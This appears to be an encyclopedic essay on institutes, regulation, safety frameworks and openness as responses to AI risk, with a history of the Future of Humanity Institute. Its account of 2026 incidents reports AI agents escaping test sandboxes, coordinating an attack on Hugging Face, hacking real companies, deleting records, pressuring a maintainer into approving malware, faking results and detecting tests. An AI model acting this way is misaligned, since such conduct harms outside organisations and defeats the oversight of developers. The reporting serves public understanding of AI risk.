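# Institutes, think tanks, regulation and openness as responses to AI risk

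## Why scientists and companies began to organise for AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. Since about 2000 the term has also covered a growing set of organisations, company promises and laws with that aim. Most of them concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing computer code and solving mathematics problems. The companies and laboratories that train frontier models are called developers, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known. Because capabilities keep advancing, a model that led the field two years ago is usually no longer a frontier model.

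The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market. Governments initiated this survey of the evidence at a summit in 2023. Most organised responses concentrate on malicious use and malfunctions. Malicious use is when a person causes harm with a working model, for example through fraud, a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. In a malfunction, the model itself fails, as when it gives wrong medical advice or writes code that breaks.

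A system that acts against its developer's intentions is harder to picture. It may be perfectly good at its task, but it uses means that the developer would have forbidden. In the worst version, people lose control of it. According to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control in September 2026 as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A remedy for one of these worries may do little for another. For example, a filter that blocks requests for weapon recipes has no effect on a system that breaks into a server to look for the answers to its test.

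AI developers are in a race when each fears that taking more care will let a rival get ahead. A company that believes another six months of testing would be wise may still release its model now, because it expects a rival to release anyway and take the customers and investors. Every company can reason like this even if all of them would prefer a slower pace. The *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology, dates the present race to late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and set off a contest with Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The fear is much older. In 1966 Cecil Maxwell argued in *Other Worlds than Ours* that major nations would have to hand control to machines or be dominated by nations that already had.

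### Two problems: missing knowledge and wrong incentives

Nobody knew how to make very capable systems reliably safe. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the problem in 1960. I. J. Good, who introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, thought that a machine far cleverer than people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Neither he nor anyone else knew how to meet that condition. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known illustration, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which would do enormous damage without any malice. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives to preserve itself and acquire resources.

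These arguments were about machines that did not exist, and a sceptic could fairly reply that nobody had observed what they described. Thinking still shifted, including at the field's first organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It began in 2000 with the mission of building a friendly, self-improving AI. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that it later turned to reducing the risk of an unfriendly one.

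In 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, a personal estimate not based on any measured rate. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

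The other problem was that no developer was paid to go slowly. A company has commercial reasons to prevent failures that its customers notice, but weaker ones to prevent harm to outsiders, and it stands to gain very large sums by moving fast. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a count of $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that California attracted in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

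OpenAI's founding documents and later legal settlements contain rules that only make sense if their drafters expected that commercial interests might conflict with safety. In its Charter, a statement of principles, the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and to start helping it. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a further concession that directors must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, considers this the most important of twenty concessions.

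Making models safe and managing competition between developers are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. If researchers found a method that made models safe but delayed each release by a year, a developer that used it would fall behind in a race. If every developer agreed to slow down instead, they would have more time but would still need to find a method.

Companies founded with safety in mind don't fit neatly on either side of this divide. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The argument for such a company is that if someone is going to build these systems, it should be someone careful. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* describes an ongoing disagreement between people who would persuade developers to stop advancing capabilities and people who would keep the most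 responsible developers in the lead. The center, a nonprofit, has treated Anthropic as another competitor in the race. In November 2026 it led a public statement, with more than 1,000 signatories, that accused the company of racing towards superintelligence and weakening its safety commitments.

### Which response addresses which problem

Research institutes address gaps in knowledge about AI safety, mainly by publishing new findings under their own names. These findings cover how to test a model, detect when it is deceiving its users, and keep its behaviour within limits.

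Think tanks help turn research findings into rules by giving policymakers analysis and proposals. Timing is difficult because of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to severe harm.

Promises and laws change companies' incentives. A company that publicly promises to test its models, or to hold back a dangerous one, makes it more embarrassing to skip those precautions later. If its rivals make the same promise, each also has a little less reason to fear that the others will skip them. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated documents containing such promises in 2025. A law goes further because it can penalise violations and bind companies that would never have promised anything.

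Openness is a response to a different fear, that a few companies will hold a very powerful technology and be the only ones who know what it can do. This kind of openness does little to slow a race. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argued for it in a comment that OpenAI (2026) published with its account of the July attack on his company: "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related argument, writing that the safer future is one in which power is widely spread.

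### Timeline, 2000 to December 2026

The dates up to 2023 follow the *Timeline of AI safety*.

- July 2000: Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.
- 2005: The Future of Humanity Institute opens.
- 2014: Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and the Future of Life Institute starts work.
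- 2015: OpenAI launches with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman.
- 2016: The Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Partnership on AI launch.
- 2017: Researchers meet at Asilomar and agree a list of AI principles.
- 2019: The Center for Security and Emerging Technology opens with a five-year grant of $55 million.
- 2021: Former OpenAI staff found Anthropic.
- Late 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
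- 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter in favour of a pause in AI development.
- November 2023: Governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and 28 countries sign a declaration.
- May 2024: A second summit takes place in Seoul.
- January 2025: The first *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- February 2025: A third summit takes place in Paris.
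- October 2025: OpenAI completes its restructuring, as Not For Private Gain records.
- February 2026: Bengio and colleagues publish the second *International AI Safety Report*.
- 16 July 2026: Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent system.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that the agents were its own.
- September 2026: Dario Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of slower development, which IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* summarises.
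- September 2026: The leaders of Finland and Norway announce a declaration in favour of mandatory testing before release, as the Hindustan Times reports.
- Late September 2026: OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.
- 12 November 2026: Four advocacy groups sue five AI companies, as the Center for AI Safety reports.
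- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic sells shares to the public.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and datasets. No human operator had ordered the attack. An agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a command line, that works through a task in many steps with little human direction.

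OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, using a set of test problems called ExploitGym. To find the upper limit of their ability, it ran them with fewer of the usual refusals and without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products. According to OpenAI, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never intended to release. The models went to Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* quotes an outside security specialist who traced the trouble to roughly 200 impossible tasks. In his view, the agents should have failed these tasks instead of looking for a way round them.

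Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI had intended to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected a few separate breakouts, or a single agent starting several helpers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she describes the scale as the first of five things she had got badly wrong (Cotra, 2026).

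The agents exchanged about 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers to a log of more than 17,000 events on the receiving side. The figures for agents are estimates. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that the investigators had an enormous volume of logs, that some activity had left no record, and that they used other AI agents to help read the logs.

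Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, made it public before OpenAI did. It caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system and did not mention OpenAI in its opening account. OpenAI went public the next day. It wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This seems to be true, but IBTimes UK dates the discovery to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

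There had been earlier signs. Drawing on details that OpenAI released, Not For Private Gain writes that the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that it did not need to be stopped. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July; OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The campaign is critical of OpenAI, but the company itself has conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*.

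People disagree about what the incident is evidence of. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" about what capable agents can now do. California's attorney general, in his November lawsuit, called it the foreseeable result of careless testing. Both can be right. OpenAI did not know how to keep its agents within bounds, or at least failed to apply what it knew. The role of incentives is more of an inference, since the dates show that testing resumed within days but not why. Delangue still puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, as Exame reports, and one incident cannot settle whether he is right.

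### Similar incidents at OpenAI and other developers

Other developers soon reported cases of their own. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three outside organisations, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). By September it had disclosed four incidents. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package that real systems installed. Meta acknowledged in August that one of its models had breached another company's systems. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

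According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI's agents worked their way around restrictions, whereas the other three companies blamed faulty test set-ups that had left models connected to the internet. A faulty set-up explains how a model could reach a real company, but it explains less well what the model did next. In October Anthropic described a test in which its model Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malware. The company told the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people, but still found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", the Associated Press reports.

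Several disclosures followed outside pressure. Meta was confirming a press report, and Google was answering an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a public health-statistics portal in June, and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. In October it disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data, two of which it rated critical. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company had taken months to discover or disclose them. A further disclosure on 18 November concerned an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

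The number of such incidents depends heavily on what one counts. METR had documented 44 cases across major developers, including agents that faked results and agents that broke out of tests, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California alleges at least 80 cyber incidents involving OpenAI's agents besides the Hugging Face attack, according to Grande (2026) in *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Business Today's *AI safety alarms grow* reports that researchers are reviewing tens of thousands of episodes, but some of those are deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave under test. Reporting presumably also rose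 after July because people had started looking for incidents.

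## What it means for a response to work

People who say that a safety measure "worked" can mean very different things. A response to AI risk can succeed at four levels:

- Output: someone produces something, such as a report, a signed declaration or a new way of testing models.
- Uptake: someone with influence over AI development adopts it. A company writes the test into its policies, for example, or a legislature puts it into a bill.
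- Behaviour: a developer acts differently, perhaps by delaying a release.
- Outcome: people suffer less harm.

Output is the easiest to count and outcome is the one that matters. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next.

More than 100 experts guided the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Yet a year after the first edition, Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn any of it into law. The report makes no policy recommendations, so this does not mean it failed to meet its own aims. But a government can nominate a panel member and welcome the findings without acting on them.

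A response can also be adopted without changing much. Many developers now have their own safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when a model reaches them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve developers on risk governance, which covers who decides about a risk, who can challenge the decision and who audits it. The median score was 20%, with Cohere lowest at 7% and Anthropic highest at 49%. Eight of the twelve scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero for internal audit. A company may do more than its published framework reveals, but if nobody is responsible for holding product teams to the framework, adopting it may not affect any releases.

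A response can change behaviour and still fail to reduce harm. The attack on Hugging Face began inside the kind of test for dangerous capabilities that safety researchers had long urged developers to run. A test can also run without incident but miss the danger because the model detected that it was being tested.

### The counterfactual effect

The counterfactual effect of a response is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This effect may be zero even when the result is good.

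Suppose ten companies promise to publish their safety tests, and a year later eight of them do. Compliance is 80%, but if six of the eight were already publishing and would have continued anyway, the promise led at most two companies to publish.

The promise may not explain why both companies started publishing, because they may have had other reasons, such as a large customer who demanded the results. One way to check is to look at ten similar companies that promised nothing. If six of them published at the start and seven did a year later, one company began without a promise, and the estimated effect of the promise falls from two companies to one. The effect can also be larger even when compliance is low. If none of the original ten had published before the promise and four did afterwards, compliance would be only 40%, but the promise might explain all four.

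Scorecards such as the AI Safety Index, or the audit of the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, grade what companies do, but they do not by themselves show what the promises changed.

Good comparisons are hard to find in AI. There are few frontier developers, and those that sign a commitment may be the ones that already intended to keep it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, from the oversight of sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. Rost cautions that six cases can reveal a pattern but cannot establish a cause. The voluntary commitments combine some of the most capable AI in the sample with the weakest institutional design, so either may explain the poor oversight.

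The same difficulty applies to outcomes. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet. The other could also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, including some that Active Site had arranged to run without their biosecurity safeguards. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of the group with the models, a difference that was not statistically significant.

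If no novice made a virus with a chatbot's help in the summer of 2025, that would be weak evidence that the safeguards had worked, because the chatbots in the trial made no measurable difference even with some safeguards off. The trial covered only novices and that summer's models, so its result may not hold for trained biologists or later models.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

Random assignment avoids the need to find comparable groups, and researchers have used it to study professional codes of ethics, which are similar to safety promises. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for people in computing, intends its code as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code serves that purpose in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), with 63 software engineering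 students and 105 American developers who had at least five years' experience.

Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as a lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards.

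Everyone then read 11 vignettes, each a short description of a dilemma, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven vignettes came from questions that developers had posted online and four from an older study of business ethics. In one, the developer could copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose to copy the data, as did six of the 56 who had not.

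The code made no statistically significant difference on any vignette, for students or professionals, even when the researchers left out the students who had barely looked at the background page. In a news release from NC State (2018), the researchers' university, Murphy-Hill called it admirable for the ACM to maintain a code, but asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

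This does not prove that codes are useless. On a vignette about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the same action, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the gap. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compares a written code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with no appeal at all.

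The result is also at most suggestive for AI developers. A vignette study measures what people intend to do, and the participants faced no deadline or manager and had no bonus at stake. It cannot show how a code affects behaviour over several years in a company that trains its staff in it and dismisses those who break it. The participants were also making individual choices, whereas a safety framework is supposed to constrain a whole company.

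McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier experiments in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when a code of ethics was present, and two that found no significant effect.

They also found something they had not set out to test. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who recognised the story would have built the software, while some of the others would have. Knowledge of the scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who followed the news may have been more scrupulous to begin with. But it is at least plausible that a notorious failure influences people more than a list of principles does.

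Many foreign policy experts expect governments to respond similarly. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious AI accident the most likely trigger for change. Only 5% expect domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

### What experts expect to work

Experiments on safety measures are scarce, so people often rely on surveys of experts. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices that developers might adopt, and 51 replied. About 98% of respondents agreed that developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict unsafe uses and attack models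 to expose their weaknesses (red teaming).

The survey records consensus better than it ranks measures. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each practice, and under 5% of all ratings expressed disagreement. AI company staff were more favourable than academics, with average ratings of 1.54 and 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Their anonymous answers do not commit their employers to anything, and respondents were judging what developers should do, which is different from judging what would reduce harm.

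Experts also ranked testing for dangerous capabilities highly as an area for further research. In *Expert Survey* (2025), six of the ten highest-ranked approaches involved improving these evaluations.

Experts consulted by RAND, an American research organisation, were less hopeful. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts over three rounds in early 2025 about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts had little enthusiasm for most of the measures and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the rounds. They thought incentives to find and disclose risks, along with voluntary standards, were the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least.

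Third-party audits had almost unanimous support in one survey, while mandatory audits ranked near the bottom in the other. The two groups answered different questions. Someone can consistently believe that a developer should invite auditors and that an American law requiring audits would be undesirable or would never pass.

The largest of these surveys of AI specialists asked about safety measures in general. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. They first assumed that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and then that they would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce risk. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Under the second assumption, the average estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 fell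 from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competition between developers, but it did not fall below 5% for any risk.

Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the "pragmatic" efforts vague. One expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few more tests, so the drop from 21.5% to 12% doesn't show which measures they had faith in. The researchers describe the numbers as a summary of what the experts believed, not real-world frequencies.

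Some forecasts estimate the effect of specific measures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the risk that humans would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers kept their models closed and stopped users from getting round the safeguards, and the law also required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

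These numbers are precise, but they are still expectations. None of the surveys compared developers that had adopted a measure with developers that had not. Experts who expect audits to work may be right, but surveying more of them does not show whether audits have prevented harm, particularly if they have all read the same arguments.

Experts in this area can also be badly wrong. Before the Active Site results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure of 5.2%. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, had a median forecast of 40%, while superforecasters were closer at 16%.

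Experts have also erred in the other direction. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Although neither mistake concerned a safety measure directly, estimating what a safeguard will prevent requires estimating what AI would make possible without it. Surveys can help to choose which measures to test first, but they cannot replace testing.

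### Safety washing

Safety washing is visible safety activity that doesn't change what a developer does. A company might publish a framework, fund some research and sign a declaration, and gain credit with customers, recruits and legislators without changing its release dates. If legislators then decide a law is unnecessary, the activity has made matters worse.

The race between developers makes the charge plausible, because a developer gives up far less by publishing a document than by accepting a delay. According to McNamara and colleagues, Wood and Rimmer made a similar complaint about corporate codes of ethics in 2003, arguing that the codes became popular because they let organisations appear ethical.

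But the charge is also a counterfactual claim that the developer would have acted the same way without the framework. A critic needs evidence for that, just as the company does when it claims credit. A low governance score doesn't show whether the company would have done even less without a framework.

Defenders reply that a public statement gives other people something to hold a company to. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety and its fellow signatories could accuse Anthropic of weakening its commitments only because Anthropic had published them. McNamara and colleagues note that a code also gives staff a reason to refuse an unethical instruction. Breaking a voluntary promise carries no legal penalty of its own, but a court may treat a false public claim about safety as deception.

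The reply is sound, but it depends on someone having the power to act. Rost, borrowing from the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three conditions: outsiders can observe what a company does, the company has to justify itself before a competent body, and that body can impose consequences. A published promise helps outsiders observe the company and gives the body something to judge it against, but it doesn't give the body power to impose consequences.

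McNamara and colleagues recount that software engineers at Volkswagen objected to management about the cheating software but did not take their concerns to the authorities. The company had broken binding pollution limits and eventually paid about $30 billion, whereas an AI developer that breaks a voluntary commitment may face only bad publicity. Critics who pursue only precise promises also give companies a reason to make vague ones, and they have no broken promise to point to when a developer publishes nothing.

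## Independent research institutes

Research institutes are the oldest organised response to AI risk. They publish new research, in forms such as proofs, books, surveys and methods for testing models. Their money comes from donors, public grants or a university rather than from selling AI. Their researchers decide what to publish, including results that would embarrass an AI developer.

A company laboratory can do science as good as an institute's, but its parent company earns money from the models and can hold back a paper that would help a rival or worry customers. A think tank may be as independent as any institute, but its proposals fail if no official reads them, even if they are correct. In practice the categories overlap, since many institutes brief ministers and an institute with a single donor is independent only as long as the donor approves.

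### Two hard cases

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has called itself an institute since 2000 but has fitted the definition for only part of that time, because an organisation that is trying to build an AI is a developer, however small. MIRI now says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". That is compatible with its stated mission of building a friendly AI, because the founders wanted a benevolent machine soon. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that they launched a programming language, Flare, in 2001 to help build one and cancelled it two years later.

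Between 2000 and 2003, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, and MIRI turned to that problem. It became fully a research institute in 2013, when it cut back public outreach and concentrated on mathematics. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had given it more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

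MIRI then changed its priorities again. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably come before research, with the aim of securing an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) calls this "a major shift in focus". MIRI still supports some technical research, but these priorities make it closer to a think tank or a campaign than to a research institute.

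OpenAI presented itself as a research laboratory when it launched in 2015. It was a nonprofit that pledged to share its work, so on paper it looked like an institute. According to Fortune (2023), the founders chose nonprofit status in response to Google's $600 million purchase of the AI company DeepMind in 2014, because they feared that Google's lead would grow into a monopoly. A nonprofit that wants to keep up with Google has to build what Google builds, and OpenAI now trains and sells frontier models. What an organisation is trying to build is therefore a better guide to what it will become than its legal form alone.

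### The argument for institutes

The argument that institutes make AI safer has four premises:

1. Important questions about AI safety are neglected.
2. A body that is protected from commercial and academic pressure can make progress on them.
3. Its ideas and its people reach developers and governments.
4. Developers then build AI more safely.

If any of these is false, an institute may publish excellent books and change nothing.

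For a long time, it was easy to argue that AI safety was neglected. A grants competition in 2015, fifteen years after MIRI's founding, was the first to offer mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety. The best objection today is that the neglect has ended. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wrote in its closing statement that AI laboratories, government agencies and nonprofits now pursue topics that once struggled to survive in a single philosophy department. A new institute has to find questions that much richer companies have a reason to avoid, such as whether their own safeguards work.

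Protection from outside pressure does not guarantee progress. MIRI had no product to ship and spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, according to MIRI (2024). By 2020 its leaders doubted that their own research, or the field's, would produce results in time. MIRI now writes that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency". People free of outside pressure can also lose touch with outside evidence. Asked about the AI safety movement's mistakes, respondents in *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) mentioned insularity and too much reliance on theoretical argument, though they did not agree on a single list. MIRI's failure may only mean that the problem is hard, since company laboratories have not solved it either.

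Ideas and people can reach a developer without making it more careful. An executive may accept that superintelligence is dangerous and conclude that he should build it before someone else does. A researcher who takes a job at a developer brings technical skill as well as caution, and the company may use the skill more than the caution.

Even good safety research can have mixed results. After a period at FHI, the researcher Jan Leike helped to create reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Ough notes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that every major large language model now depends on it. The method makes models more likely to do what people ask, which also makes them easier to sell, and a more profitable product gives every developer more reason to hurry.

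### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI, at the University of Oxford, is the best-documented test of this argument. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history by a researcher who joined in January 2006 and stayed to the end, and who warns that his account is not unbiased. Tom Ough, a journalist who interviewed former staff for the magazine *Asterisk*, is more critical, though the magazine discloses funding from Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's biggest donor.

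The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the institute in 2005 with a three-year grant. The money was a small part of a gift from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who gave Oxford more than £70 million in all. Bostrom hired three researchers, didn't require them to teach, and tried to keep university business away from them. Because the university made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone, he offered contracts of two or three years and renewed about 30% of them.

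The protection was incomplete from the start. FHI published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg concedes that it may have written a fair number of its early publications to satisfy grants. Its first large project, funded by the European Union, was about the ethics of human enhancement. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million, a fifth of FHI's funding up to 2016, for work on how shared risk models might endanger the insurance industry. This work was only indirectly connected to the institute's interests.

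AI became a main subject at FHI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. FHI had hired two technical AI safety researchers by 2012. Its staff also wrote formal versions of arguments that had circulated informally, including the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. Bostrom's colleague Eric Drexler disagreed with his picture of AI, arguing in 2019 that many tasks don't need a goal-seeking agent and that a collection of narrower AI services could provide much of the benefit with less risk.

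The institute also studied how people might govern AI. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of a race between AI teams, in which a winner-takes-all prize can push the teams to rush. In 2017 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers, who expected human-level AI within a few decades and gave a non-trivial probability to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI came out of an FHI workshop. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, co-founded Anthropic three years later.

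Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. Some later moved to organisations where they could affect AI development directly. Leike became head of alignment at OpenAI and then joined Anthropic. Owain Evans helped create a test of whether models answer truthfully, and Ough reports that major developers still use it. The governance team, FHI's largest, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Toby Ord works on AI governance elsewhere in Oxford, and Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to make AI fundamentally safe.

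Governments listened too. Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in 2015, and British prime minister Boris Johnson quoted Ord's book *The Precipice* to the UN General Assembly in 2021.

This is strong evidence that an institute's people and ideas can spread to other organizations, but weaker evidence that FHI was the cause. People who already cared about AI risk applied to work there, and some would have joined the same companies anyway. Sandberg himself writes that FHI was often not the only early actor and that outside associates did much of the work to build these fields. Being quoted in a speech is a form of influence, but it doesn't oblige any developer to do anything.

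### How FHI closed

In 2018 Open Philanthropy made the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which FHI was part of, and £13.3 million of it went to FHI. The institute left a large part of that money unspent. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Lead researchers and junior staff left, and in late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

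Sandberg describes FHI's final years as "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". His colleagues invented a unit of effort called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Ough reports that a donor offered to expand an FHI project that forecast the spread of COVID-19, but the expansion never happened because accepting the money through the university proved too difficult.

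The faculty also had grievances. Ough found that FHI had a reputation for being difficult. Its staff travelled without risk assessments, and once they failed to cancel a visitor's SIM card and left the faculty to pay. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator of the institute, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When the research leader Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned in 2021, he wrote a letter to Bostrom criticising him for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of the institute's relations with the university. Sandberg accepts part of this criticism, listing too little investment in university politics among FHI's failures.

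In January 2023, Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had used a racial slur and written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August that it did not consider him a racist. Bostrom says Oxford told him that it closed FHI because it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him, but its public statement gives no specific reason for the closure.

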